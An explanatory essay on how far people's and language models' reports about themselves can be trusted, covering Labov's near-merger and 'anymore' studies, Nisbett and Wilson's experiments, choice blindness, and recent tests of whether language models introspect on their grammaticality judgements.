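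Each person also read out a shuffled list of the two words, then listened to ten of their own recordings and said whether each meant the boat or the animal. All 15 people from outside the area got all ten right, but only two of the 21 Philadelphians did. One student, Kelly R., produced two groups of vowels that did not overlap, with averages 161 hertz apart, but she answered "ferry" every time.

To check whether these recordings were just harder to tell apart than the outsiders', Labov and colleagues ran a second experiment in which both groups heard the same recordings of Jed F., a speaker who distinguished the words moderately well. Seven of nine outsiders identified all ten words, compared with three of 21 Philadelphians.

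The Philadelphians may also have heard the difference in ordinary conversation and been confused only by the task of labelling words. To test this, Labov and colleagues wrote a story about a baseball coach who has to choose between Murray, a boy who drops every ball, and a girl nicknamed Merion after a local suburb. At the end the coach says either "I gotta play Merion there" or "I gotta play Murray in there". The interviewer asked whether the coach had done the right thing, and worked out from the conversation which child the listener thought had played. Of the outsiders, 14 out of 15 understood correctly, compared with 14 out of 21 Philadelphians. The gap is only on the edge of statistical significance, although the second experiment produced a similar one. It suggests that many Philadelphians ignore the difference even when they are following a story.

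Labov (1996), in *When Intuitions Fail*, describes a test in which people heard two pairs of sounds and had to say which pair contained two different sounds. Philadelphians did about as well as outsiders when the vowels were 100 hertz apart, so they could hear the difference. But they did worse than outsiders at 300 hertz, although the larger difference should have been easier to hear. Labov's explanation is that listeners recognise the words "ferry" and "furry" once the vowels are far enough apart, and the Philadelphians' belief that these words sound the same then interferes with their judgement.

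A Philadelphian who says "They're the same" is therefore roughly right about how they understand the words but wrong about how they pronounce them. Nobody has fully explained how children learn to produce a difference that the adults around them don't notice.

Linguists were slow to accept near-mergers because they assumed that speakers know what they say. In a 1953 dissertation, David de Camp reported that some San Franciscans could produce a contrast but not hear it. The examiners said this was impossible and that de Camp must have transcribed the sounds wrongly. De Camp hedged the claim and began to doubt the transcriptions. More than twenty years later, de Camp reread Labov's work on the subject and realised that the data had probably been right.

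### Forms that speakers reject but use

In Philadelphia and some other parts of the United States, people say "Cars are sure expensive anymore" to mean that cars are expensive nowadays. In the early 1970s, Labov's team found twelve people who used such sentences freely but rejected them entirely when questioned. One was Jack Greenberg, a 58-year-old builder, whose answers were so convincing that Labov accepted them. Two weeks later a colleague overheard Greenberg asking a plumber, "Do you know what's a lousy show anymore?" Another speaker said she had never heard the expression, though she had used it earlier in the same interview.

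These twelve cases show that the mismatch exists, but not how common it is. Speakers' answers also depend on how the question is put. Labov mentions a fieldworker who got erratic answers with a neutral example, then much more consistent ones after switching to "Farmers are pretty scarce around here anymore". In that region "anymore" tends to go with complaints, so a speaker might honestly reject a cheerful sentence they would never say.

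People also misjudge how they say goodbye. Labov asked 33 people what last words they used most often in a conversation and compared their answers with 234 conversations observed at around the same time. The most common ending was "bye-bye", but people usually didn't believe this when told, because they thought of it as childish.

An outsider may sometimes describe a form better than people who grew up with it. In African American English, "She BIN married", with a low, heavily stressed "BIN", means that she married long ago and is still married. When John Rickford surveyed adults in Philadelphia, Black respondents gave this meaning in 85% of cases and white respondents in 37%. But in a 1984 survey, mostly of university students, white students with many Black friends or schoolmates gave this meaning more often than Black students did. Labov thinks that contact with mainstream English had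 obscured the Black students' intuitions, while the white students were reporting what they had heard others say.

If that is right, speakers had no privileged access here, and listening to other people was a better guide than their own intuitions. But Labov sorted the students by their friends and schooling, not by how they spoke, so some of the Black students may never have used the form. The interviewers weren't familiar with it and had to learn the pronunciation for the survey.

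### The "wanna" experiment

Labov thinks speakers' judgements are reliable for the great majority of sentences that linguists cite, and he doesn't conclude that linguists should stop asking for them. The problem, in his view, is that linguists don't know which sentences are the exceptions. One judgement he tested had been very important to grammatical theory.

"Teddy is the man I want to succeed" is ambiguous. The speaker may want to take over from Teddy, or may want Teddy to do well. Linguists noticed around 1970 that "Teddy is the man I wanna succeed" seems to have only the first meaning. In Chomsky's later account, when the sentence has the second meaning, there is an unpronounced trace of the missing subject between "want" and "to", which stops the two words from merging into "wanna".

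Karins and Nagy tested the judgement without asking anyone what sounded grammatical. Their participants heard a story in which a mailman and an old lady struggle over some money while a policewoman and a big strong man stand nearby. The story ended with either "Which one would you want to help?" or "Which one would you wanna help?" People who took the question to be about who should receive help (the object reading) chose between the mailman and the old lady, while those who took it to be about who should do the helping (the subject reading) chose between the policewoman and the strong man.

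With "want to", only seven of 39 people (18%) gave the object reading, probably because the story mentioned the two possible helpers last. With "wanna", 50 of 77 (65%) did, so "wanna" changed the interpretation in the direction the linguists' judgement predicted, and by enough to outweigh the story's effect. But the other 27 people (35%) gave the reading that was supposed to be ungrammatical.

People also produce the supposedly impossible form. Labov quotes President George Bush in 1992: "You'll have to decide who you wanna lead this country." *The distribution of wanna-contraction*, a set of course notes from the University of Pennsylvania, reports an experiment in which 14 adults used "wanna" 10.6% of the time where linguists' rule forbids it, and more than 50% of the time where the rule allows it. The notes also include a check of 32 random examples from American public radio. Speakers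 contracted "want to" in 12 of the 14 sentences where the rule allows it, and in two of the 18 where it doesn't.

The contrast that linguists noticed is therefore real, but it is a strong tendency rather than an absolute ban. The University of Pennsylvania notes suggest that the ban could still be absolute, because the exceptions might be "want to" blurred by fast speech rather than the separate word "wanna". This is possible, since speakers blur "t" after "n" in many other words, but it is hard to test because the two would sound alike.

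Linguists have had even less success explaining the contrast than describing it. After some fifty years, they largely agree that it exists, but not on why English speakers make it. Some recent accounts hold that the trace breaks the rhythm of the sentence between "want" and "to", which keeps the two words from merging. The notes describe listening for such a break in recordings of sentences like "Who do you want to lead America?" and finding no sign of one.

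## Nisbett and Wilson's experiments on people's stated reasons

Recordings can show whether New Yorkers pronounce the "r" they claim to pronounce, but psychologists have to test people's stated reasons for a choice indirectly. They change something that affects people's choices, then ask them why they chose as they did. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) brought together the best-known evidence of this kind, including several small experiments of their own. They concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices, and explain those choices using theories about what usually causes what.

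### Stockings and detergents

In one experiment, 52 shoppers looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row, said which pair was the best quality and explained why. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have made a difference, nearly everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, after failing to influence shoppers with the smell of the garments. They guess that shoppers look from left to right and put off choosing until they have seen everything.

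In another experiment, on word choice, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs and then did a word-association task. Students who had memorised "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the eight such pairs doubled the frequency of the target word, from 10% to 20%. The students explained that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it or that they liked the box. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the pairs.

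When Nisbett and Wilson asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said that the pairs had probably influenced them. To check these answers, the researchers estimated how many students each pair had influenced. Suppose that 20 out of 100 students who learned "ocean-moon" say "Tide", compared with 10 out of 100 who didn't learn it. The pair then influenced about ten students. If five students report an influence, the ratio of reports to estimated cases is 50%. The actual ratios ranged from 0% to 244%. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others many more students reported one than the pair had probably affected.

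The same arithmetic makes it hard to say that any particular student was wrong. About half of those who said "Tide" after learning the pair would have said it anyway, and the experiment can't identify them. Even the others, who overlooked the pair's influence, may have named part of the cause when they said "My mother uses Tide", since "ocean-moon" is unlikely to make someone think of a brand they have never heard of. Nisbett and Wilson accept that their participants may often have been right that something else mattered more.

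This defence is weaker for the stockings, because no pair had a better knit than the others. But position may have affected the choice by changing how the knit looked. A shopper who says "This one looked finer" could be correctly reporting the last step leading to the choice, while missing what made the pair look finer.

Nisbett and Wilson also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong about their reasons, so their results don't show how often people are wrong in general. However, their predictions about what would influence participants were about as inaccurate as the participants' reports. Most of the factors they expected to matter had no effect, and many that they expected to have no effect influenced people.

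### Why the comparison with observers matters

Nisbett and Wilson's argument has four steps:

1. A factor changed what people chose, which the experimenters know because they varied it.
2. The people who made the choices denied that it had affected them, or named something else.
3. Observers who had only read a description of the situation gave much the same reasons.
4. The participants could therefore have got their reasons where the observers did, from common beliefs about why people do things, without observing anything in themselves.

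The first two steps show only that people make mistakes, which could happen even if they look inward and misread what they find. The third step suggests where the mistakes come from, because if participants were observing themselves, even badly, their errors should differ from those of people who had nothing to observe. The comparison therefore tests for privileged access, and it works for accurate reports too.

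The fullest example is an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, in which women read a long job application from a would-be counsellor at a crisis centre. The experiment varied five details: whether the application mentioned that the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had affected each rating. Observers, who did not read an application, answered questions such as how much a person's attractiveness would affect their liking for that person.

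Nisbett and Bellows calculated the real effect of each detail by comparing average ratings with and without it. The table gives correlations, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Rating | Participants' reports with observers' guesses | Participants' reports with real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
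| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants were right about intelligence, but the observers did just as well (0.98), presumably because everyone knows that good grades suggest intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson propose that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. This standard seems right, and is much stricter than accuracy alone. But failing to meet it doesn't prove that participants lacked awareness. A participant might notice that the grades impressed her while an observer infers that they would, and both would give the same answer.

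The low correlations in the last column are weaker evidence than they look, because each is based on only five details. With five points, a correlation of 0.14 is statistically compatible with anything from about −0.85 to 0.91. The real effects are also averages across groups. If the spilled coffee made half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like the applicant less by the same amount, the average effect would be zero, yet every reader who reported an effect on herself would be right.

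In a 1978 reply, the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller argued that several of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. They reanalysed the data from the job application experiment and found clear evidence that participants did have access to their mental processes. They also objected that Nisbett and Wilson never define the processes people are supposed to be unable to report. When an acquaintance said he had remembered his mother's maiden name by first thinking of his uncle's surname, Nisbett and Wilson called the uncle's surname an intermediate result and said the process that produced it remained hidden. If every reported step counts as a "result", no report could count against the theory. In 1988, Peter White also found the distinction between processes and results too unclear to test.

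*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) raises a different objection. It argues that comparing observers' answers with participants' is a confounded test because of demand characteristics, the cues from which people in an experiment can infer what answer the researcher expects. Psychologists were already detecting such cues by using observers who had only heard about an experiment. If these observers give the same answers as the participants, the participants may have said what seemed to be expected. The match would then show how people behave when a researcher questions them, but not what they could have reported in other circumstances.

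### Ericsson and Simon's conditions for reliable reports

Smith and Miller recommended asking when people have access to their mental processes, instead of whether they have it. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, gave the most influential answer, which is that access depends on what passes through a person's attention. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head briefly holds intermediate results such as 315, which is 7 times 45, and can report them. Someone adding 3 and 4 remembers that the answer is 7, so they have no steps to report.

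In Ericsson and Simon's model, people can reliably report information they attended to during a task if they report it at the time or immediately afterwards. Reports become unreliable when people never attended to the information, or have forgotten it, and so have to infer the answer. Practice makes the steps of a task automatic, so an expert may have less to report than a beginner.

The wording of the question also matters. If an experimenter asks "Did you use X as a subgoal?", a yes is weak evidence, because the person could say it without remembering anything. An unprompted report that they were first trying to get X is much stronger evidence. Ericsson and Simon are particularly wary of general questions about how someone did a whole series of tasks, because these encourage people to theorise.

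"Why did you choose these stockings?" is a bad question by these standards. The shopper probably never thought about position as a reason, so they have to infer an answer, and a bystander can make the same inference. Ericsson and Simon therefore accept many of Nisbett and Wilson's results but reject the general distrust of self-reports that other psychologists drew from them.

Ericsson and Simon reinterpret one classic study. In 1931 Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and typically within 45 seconds they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Nisbett and Wilson emphasise that fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step did mention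 it. The others said the solution had come in a single step, which might have left nothing in memory to report. This is a good explanation for their silence, but it doesn't explain why people to whom Maier had also given a useless hint credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

The model is hard to test unless researchers have some other way of knowing what a person attended to. If the only evidence that shoppers ignored the position of the stockings is that they didn't mention it, the model explains nothing. But it does predict that native speakers will usually have very little to report about how they chose between "a" and "the", because few skills are as well practised.

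### Choice blindness

Nisbett and Wilson could show only that a factor influenced people on average. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) devised a way to catch individuals giving a reason that could not have led to their choice. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked why they had chosen it. Three times per session, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

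People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at once. Counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something raises the figure to at most 26%. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike. When the experimenters then described such a trick as a hypothetical to the people who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted it.

Some people gave reasons that referred to features only the rejected face had, such as praising a woman's dark hair after choosing the blonde. These reasons were clearly confabulated, because the features can't have led to the choice. Other reasons must have come from the original choice, as when someone praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn face. Many reasons were too general to assign to either group.

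Raters who didn't know which photographs had been swapped found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between the reasons for real choices and those for swapped ones. Johansson and colleagues suggest that, on a radical reading, confabulation could be the norm even for real choices. But true and invented reasons can sound the same. "I liked her eyes", for example, could be either. The reasons also averaged fewer than 40 characters, so the raters had little text to judge.

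Researchers have since found choice blindness in consumer preferences, moral decisions and reports of medical symptoms, according to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, which also finds that poor memory alone does not produce the effect. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports evidence from people's pupils and behaviour that they detect some swaps without saying so. If so, 13% is too low an estimate of how often people notice, although it is still striking that they go on to defend the wrong face.

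A long interview makes a large difference to whether people notice. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the card trick with 30 students. They planned three swaps for each student, but stopped the experiment as soon as a student noticed one on seeing the card. For two of the three, the interviewer asked for a reason in the usual way. For the other, the card stayed face down while the interviewer spent 17 to 45 minutes helping the student to relive the choice. The interviewer avoided asking "why" and kept to questions about how the choice had unfolded, such as which part of a face the student had looked at first. Students detected 20 of 25 swaps (80%) after these interviews, compared with 16 of 48 (33%) without them. (The paper elsewhere gives 24 as the number of interviews.)

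Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people can gain access to their decision processes with expert help, but the result shows more directly that people can remember the face they chose. Anyone who spends half an hour recalling a face should be better at recognising a substitute, whether or not they know why they liked the original. A fairer test would compare this interview with an equally long one about the face alone. The interviewer also knew which cards were swapped, and students immediately noticed only eight of the 20 swaps they detected. Still, the study makes it harder to treat choice blindness as a fixed limit on what people can report, and briefly asking people why they chose a face while showing them the wrong photograph may be close to the worst way to find out.

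### Comparing reported weights with choices

Nisbett and Wilson knew of one group of studies in which people's reports were partly right. Researchers had asked clinical psychologists how much weight they gave different test scores in a diagnosis, and stockbrokers how much they gave factors such as growth potential. Their answers at least partly matched the weights that best predicted their decisions. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that these professionals were remembering their training. To test this, they suggested asking people for their weights before they made any decisions, or asking what weights a colleague would use, and checking whether those answers predicted the decisions just as well.

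Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran a much stronger test of this kind in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. In three experiments, each with about 240 people after exclusions, participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Participants were told to pay attention to how they chose, but not that they would have to report it afterwards.

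The researchers then worked out how much each attribute had mattered to each person. The standard model gives every option a value

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the option's score on attribute $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight the person gives that attribute. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and kitchen quality 0.20, and ignores the rest. A large home with a poor kitchen, scoring 0.9 and 0.2, has a value of 0.715. A smaller home with a good kitchen, scoring 0.5 and 0.9, has a value of 0.555, so the person should prefer the larger one. A computer can work backwards from 100 such choices to the weights that fit them best.

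Many people simplify the calculation. They may decide based on a single attribute, treat all the attributes they care about as equally important, or consider only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. Morris and colleagues fitted models for these shortcuts and their combinations too, and the full calculation fit best for only 40% of participants. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone used it, which probably made people's reports look less accurate than they were.

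The correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two experiments with homes, and 0.57 in the one with films. About half the people choosing homes used just one attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages without them were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate about their method. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported whether they had used each of the three shortcuts, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

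Observers then saw all of one participant's choices and guessed that person's weights, with a bonus for accuracy. Their average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the participants themselves. Observers were also less likely than participants to identify the correct method. This is a harder standard than Nisbett and Wilson's, whose observers knew only a general description of the situation. It also compares each person's report with that person's own choices, which avoids the problem with group averages in the job application experiment.

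These reports therefore pass a demanding version of the test that Nisbett and Wilson proposed. The result surprised even specialists. A group of 147 decision scientists predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for homes, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

Participants may still have had an advantage other than observing themselves as they chose. Someone who has always hated small homes could report a large weight for size without remembering any of the 100 choices. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the person they were judging. Neither result rules out personal knowledge of one's own tastes, so it would still be useful to ask people for their weights in advance, as Nisbett and Wilson suggested.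 To test whether the reports are grounded, Morris and colleagues propose changing people's weights with a subtle visual cue and seeing whether their reports change too. AI researchers have similarly compared reported and fitted weights in language models.

### Which reports hold up

People's reports in these experiments were most accurate when they chose deliberately between options with clearly labelled attributes. Nisbett and Wilson also accept that people generally know more than observers do about their own attention, feelings and plans. They expect people to explain their reactions correctly when the cause is both obvious and plausible, as when someone dislikes a stranger who has just hit them.

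A sincere denial that a factor influenced someone is much weaker evidence when people don't think of that factor as a reason. Bibb Latané and John Darley showed that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present. They asked participants about this subtly, directly, tactfully and bluntly, and the participants persistently said that the other people had made no difference.

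Most everyday wording is more like naming a detergent than choosing a home, because it happens in a moment and a word heard a minute earlier can affect it without seeming like a reason. But people sometimes deliberate over their words. A writer might hesitate between "a widely used software environment" and "the widely used software environment", consider whether the readers know R, and immediately tell a colleague about it. That report meets Ericsson and Simon's conditions and deserves some trust, at least about what the writer was considering. If the same writer says "the" in conversation and explains it a week later, the explanation is more likely to be a theory about English.

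## Asking a language model whether a sentence is grammatical

Morris and colleagues had to work out from 100 choices how much someone cared about the size of a home. With a language model, researchers can often read a preference directly from the probabilities it assigns to sentences. They can then ask the model about the same sentences and check whether its answers match the probabilities.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, contrast two ways of testing a model, using the opening "The keys to the cabinet". The direct method gives the model those words and compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. The metalinguistic method adds a question about language, such as "What word is most likely to come next?", and compares the same two probabilities. A model that reported perfectly on its own predictions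 would give the same result both ways, but the results may differ because adding a question changes the input.

Linguists had already begun to draw large conclusions from metalinguistic prompts. Vittoria Dentella and colleagues, for example, asked GPT-3 about rare constructions and concluded that it did not understand even common words. Hu and Levy objected that such questions test whether a model can report a generalisation as well as whether it has one. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) makes the point with an imaginary model that has never seen the word "grammatical". It could know as much grammar as any other model and still be unable to answer when asked whether a sentence is grammatical.

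Hu and Levy tested six models, the most advanced of which were versions of GPT-3.5. One task was to choose between "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the", and another was to choose between "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Directly comparing the probabilities that the models assigned almost always worked at least as well as prompting them, and prompts worked better with two sentences side by side than with one alone. The two methods agreed less as the question moved further from next-word prediction. Those models are long out of date, but a wrong answer to a grammar question is still poor evidence that a model lacks the grammar.

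### One preference measured in two ways

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used this contrast to test introspection. They tested 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights. The models were tested on minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one feature that makes one acceptable and the other not. They took 670 pairs from BLiMP, a benchmark of sentences generated from templates, and 378 from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, keeping only journal pairs that differed by a single word.

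The direct measure compares string probabilities. A sentence's string probability is the probability of its first word multiplied by the probability of each later word given the words before it. For sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$, the model's direct preference for $S_1$ is

$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

For the prompted measure, the researchers numbered the sentences 1 and 2, asked which was better, added "My answer is" and read off the probabilities of "1" and "2". Models sometimes favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers asked each question in both orders. If $p_1$ is the prompt with $S_1$ first and $p_2$ the prompt with $S_1$ second, the prompted preference is

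$$\Delta\text{Meta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\log\frac{P(\text{"1"}\mid p_1)}{P(\text{"2"}\mid p_1)} + \log\frac{P(\text{"2"}\mid p_2)}{P(\text{"1"}\mid p_2)}\Big]$$

Suppose a model gives the invented sentences "The labels on the jar are torn" ($S_1$) and "The labels on the jar is torn" ($S_2$) probabilities of six in a trillion and two in a trillion. The direct preference is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10. When the prompt lists the correct sentence first, the model gives "1" a probability of 0.8 and "2" a probability of 0.2, which contributes log 4, or 1.39. With the order reversed, it gives "1" 0.6 and "2" 0.4, which contributes log(0.4/0.6), or −0.41. The prompted measure is the average of the two, 0.49. Both measures are positive, so both favour "are", even though the model picked the wrong sentence in the second order.

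Song and colleagues used eight prompts. Five asked about English, as in "Which sentence is grammatically correct?", and three asked about the model, as in "Which sentence are you more likely to produce?" Only the last three ask for a self-report. The main analysis averages over all eight, so it could have diluted a self-advantage that appeared only in answers to those three.

### Comparing a model with its near-twin

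If a model's answers match its own probabilities better than they match an unrelated model's, introspection could explain it. Training could also explain it, because the model's answers and probabilities come from the same training and the other model was trained differently. Similarly, a woman from Norwich would predict her own pronunciation better than a New Yorker's simply by knowing how people in Norwich talk. Her predictions would show that she knows something about herself in particular only if they fit her own speech better than her twin sister's. Nisbett and Wilson compared people's explanations with observers' for the same purpose, though they kept the choice the same and varied who explained it.

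The most similar models in the study are versions of OLMo that have the same number of weights (7 billion or 13 billion) and differ only in the order in which they saw the training data. A base model and its instruction-trained version are less alike, other models from the same family are less alike still, and unrelated models are the least alike.

For every combination of models A and B, including A with itself, Song and colleagues calculated the correlation $r_{AB}$ between A's prompted preferences and B's direct preferences across the sentence pairs. They also measured the similarity $s_{AB}$ of the two models, defined as the correlation between their direct preferences. Then they fitted a regression that amounts to

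$$r_{AB} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s_{AB} + \beta_{\text{type}}$$

where $\beta_{\text{type}}$ is zero when A and B are the same model and has a separate value for each other type of pair, such as near-twins or unrelated models. The similarity term captures how much better A's answers fit B simply because the two models have similar preferences. If models introspect, the values of $\beta_{\text{type}}$ should be negative, because A's answers should fit other models less well than they fit A even after this adjustment.

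The researchers ran the test on 294 of the 1,048 sentence pairs, leaving out those on which more than 95% of the models gave the same answer. When nearly every model picks the same sentence, a model's answers are unlikely to match its own preferences better than they match those of other models.

### Accurate answers that rarely match the probabilities

All the models scored above chance with both methods. Models with fewer than 70 billion weights were more accurate when the researchers compared probabilities. Models with 70 billion or more were more accurate when prompted, so they could evidently interpret the questions.

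Yet the two methods often disagreed about individual pairs. Song and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which, like the phi coefficient in the BERT study, corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the methods agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa was only about 0.25. If each method picks the right sentence in 90 out of 100 pairs, for example, they would agree on 82% of the pairs by chance, and a kappa of 0.25 means that they agree on 86.5%. The two methods therefore make largely different mistakes. In this example, the model's probabilities would favour the right sentence in nearly seven of the ten pairs that it gets wrong when prompted.

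Low agreement doesn't rule out introspection, because a model's reports could still match its own preferences better than another model's, but there was little sign of this. Before the adjustment for similarity, only unrelated models had a significantly lower correlation than a model with itself, and the difference was just 0.03. After the adjustment, the correlation was about 0.05 higher for unrelated models and members of the same family than for a model with itself, the opposite of what introspection predicts. Near-twins showed no significant difference.

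Grammaticality may be hard to introspect about, so the researchers also tried a simpler task. They gave the same models the beginning of a sentence and two possible next words of similar frequency. One beginning, about Van Gogh, ended with "proposing", and the choices were "marriage" and "fielder". There were four sets of 1,000 items: sentences from Wikipedia, sentences from recent news, news sentences with each word replaced by a random word of the same type, and strings of random words. With real sentences, every model tends to prefer the obvious word, which hides any self-advantage. Nonsense has no obvious answer, so a model's own quirks should affect its choice more.

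The models were nearly perfect on the real sentences and close to chance on the nonsense, and they again showed no self-advantage. The table gives average correlations for the OLMo models, calculated from the published regression. The middle column includes both pairs of nearly identical models and pairs of models that differ in size.

| Material | Answers with another OLMo model's preferences | Answers with the model's own preferences |
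|---|---|---|
| Grammar, 294 pairs | 0.145 | 0.134 |
| Grammar, all pairs | 0.362 | 0.363 |
| Wikipedia | 0.354 | 0.361 |
| News | 0.395 | 0.398 |
| Nonsense sentences | 0.155 | 0.161 |
| Random words | 0.180 | 0.188 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the comparison could easily have missed introspection because near-twins can be too similar for this test. Suppose a model's answers come from its own probabilities, with a lot of noise, and correlate with them at 0.36. If its twin's probabilities correlate with its own at 0.95, the answers should correlate with the twin's probabilities at about 0.36 × 0.95, or 0.34. The self-advantage would be only 0.02, even though the answers came from the model's own probabilities. Song and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the similarity between the actual near-twins from that of a model with itself.

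Comparisons between unrelated models provide stronger evidence. If a model's answers came only from its own probabilities, their correlation with another model's preferences should fall to zero as the similarity between the two models does. In the regression for the 294 grammar pairs, the line for unrelated models still gives a correlation of about 0.08 at zero similarity, compared with an average of about 0.13 between a model's answers and its own preferences. The 0.08 is an extrapolation, but it suggests that the answers rely heavily on knowledge of English that models from different families share. The model's own preferences could still contribute a little.

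The evidence is more limited for the biggest models because none of them has a near-twin in the study. In a separate analysis of these models on the 294 pairs, the adjusted difference was −0.02 for relatives and −0.015 for unrelated models. Both are negative, as expected if the models introspect, but too small to distinguish from zero.

### Whether string probability is the right standard

The test is valid only if a model's grammatical knowledge shows up in the probabilities it gives to sentences. But, as Futrell and Mahowald point out, a sentence's probability also depends on other things, such as plausibility. GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", since people seldom write about several moons.

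Hu and colleagues explain why minimal pairs mostly avoid this problem. They treat a sentence as the result of a message $m$, which the writer expresses either grammatically ($g=1$) or with a mistake ($g=0$):

$$P(S) = \sum_{m,g} P(S\mid m,g)\,P(g\mid m)\,P(m)$$

If mistakes are rare, the probability of a grammatical sentence is roughly $P(m)$, the probability that someone wants to express that message. The probability of its ungrammatical partner is roughly $\varepsilon A\,P(m)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the small chance of a mistake and $A$ is a factor that should not vary much between pairs. Subtracting the logarithms gives

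$$\Delta\text{Direct} \approx \log P(m) - \log\big(\varepsilon A\,P(m)\big) = -\log(\varepsilon A)$$

Comparing the two sentences cancels out the effect of their message, so the remaining difference depends on the mistake. This works only if both sentences convey nearly the same message, which is a good reason to use journal examples that differ by a single word.

Hu and colleagues tested their account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. In the English tests, the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of minimal pairs. When the researchers mixed all the sentences together, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after corrections for length and word frequency. Evelina Leivada and colleagues had argued that this kind of overlap between grammatical and ungrammatical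 sentences counts against models, because people can judge a sentence without comparing it with another. Hu and colleagues reply that any system that also takes account of how likely the message is should show this overlap. This is a convincing defence of minimal pairs, but it also implies that string probability alone is not a judgement of grammaticality.

Even in a good minimal pair, the direct measure shows how rare a mistake is rather than how wrong it is. Writers often put "are" after "The key to the cabinets" because the nearby plural misleads them. A model that predicts real text well should therefore give "are" a fairly high probability, but if its grammar is accurate, it should still label "are" as clearly wrong when asked. The two measures would then differ in size without any failure of knowledge or honesty. This could explain part of the weak correlations, but it explains less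 of the low kappa, because kappa depends only on which sentence each method picks.

String probability may also miss some of a model's grammatical knowledge. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found a signal in models' activations that generally separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than string probability does, and that correlates only weakly with string probability. If prompted answers draw on that signal, they could be based on information that string probability doesn't capture. To test this, researchers would have to check whether the answers vary with the signal from sentence to sentence, and whether changing the signal changes the answers.

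### Separate knowledge behind the answers

Song and colleagues conclude that the prompted answers reflect real knowledge of language, but not the knowledge that the model uses to assign probabilities to sentences. The results for large models support this. Their answers are more accurate than their probabilities, which would be unlikely if the answers were based only on those probabilities.

This complicates an earlier suggestion by Hu and Levy. They proposed that if Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance applies to models, string probabilities correspond to competence and prompted answers to performance. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that the distinction doesn't apply, because a person can correct a slip given more time, while a model's output directly reflects what it has learned. Hu and Levy's proposal suited small models that had trouble with the questions. With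 large models, prompted answers are better than string probabilities, which would make performance better than competence, so it seems more accurate to speak of two overlapping bodies of knowledge.

As with adjective order, a model's answers may draw on text that discusses grammar. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 made no errors on one set of English parasitic gaps, which syntacticians often write about. In "Which report did you file without reading?", for example, "which report" is the object of both "file" and "reading". GPT-4 scored 83% on English sentences in which a question word belongs to two joined clauses, as in "What did Ann buy and Tom sell?", but only 29% on Norwegian ones. The difference could arise because GPT-4 relied on linguistics textbooks, which discuss English far more than Norwegian, but it could equally arise because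 GPT-4 had learned less Norwegian.

A language model could call a sentence ungrammatical without using whatever makes it avoid that sentence in its own writing. Lindsey describes a similar separation in a case study, where the mechanism a model used to judge whether it had information about a person or thing seemed to operate separately from the mechanisms that retrieved that information. Such a model could correctly answer "I know who that is" without retrieving any facts about the person.

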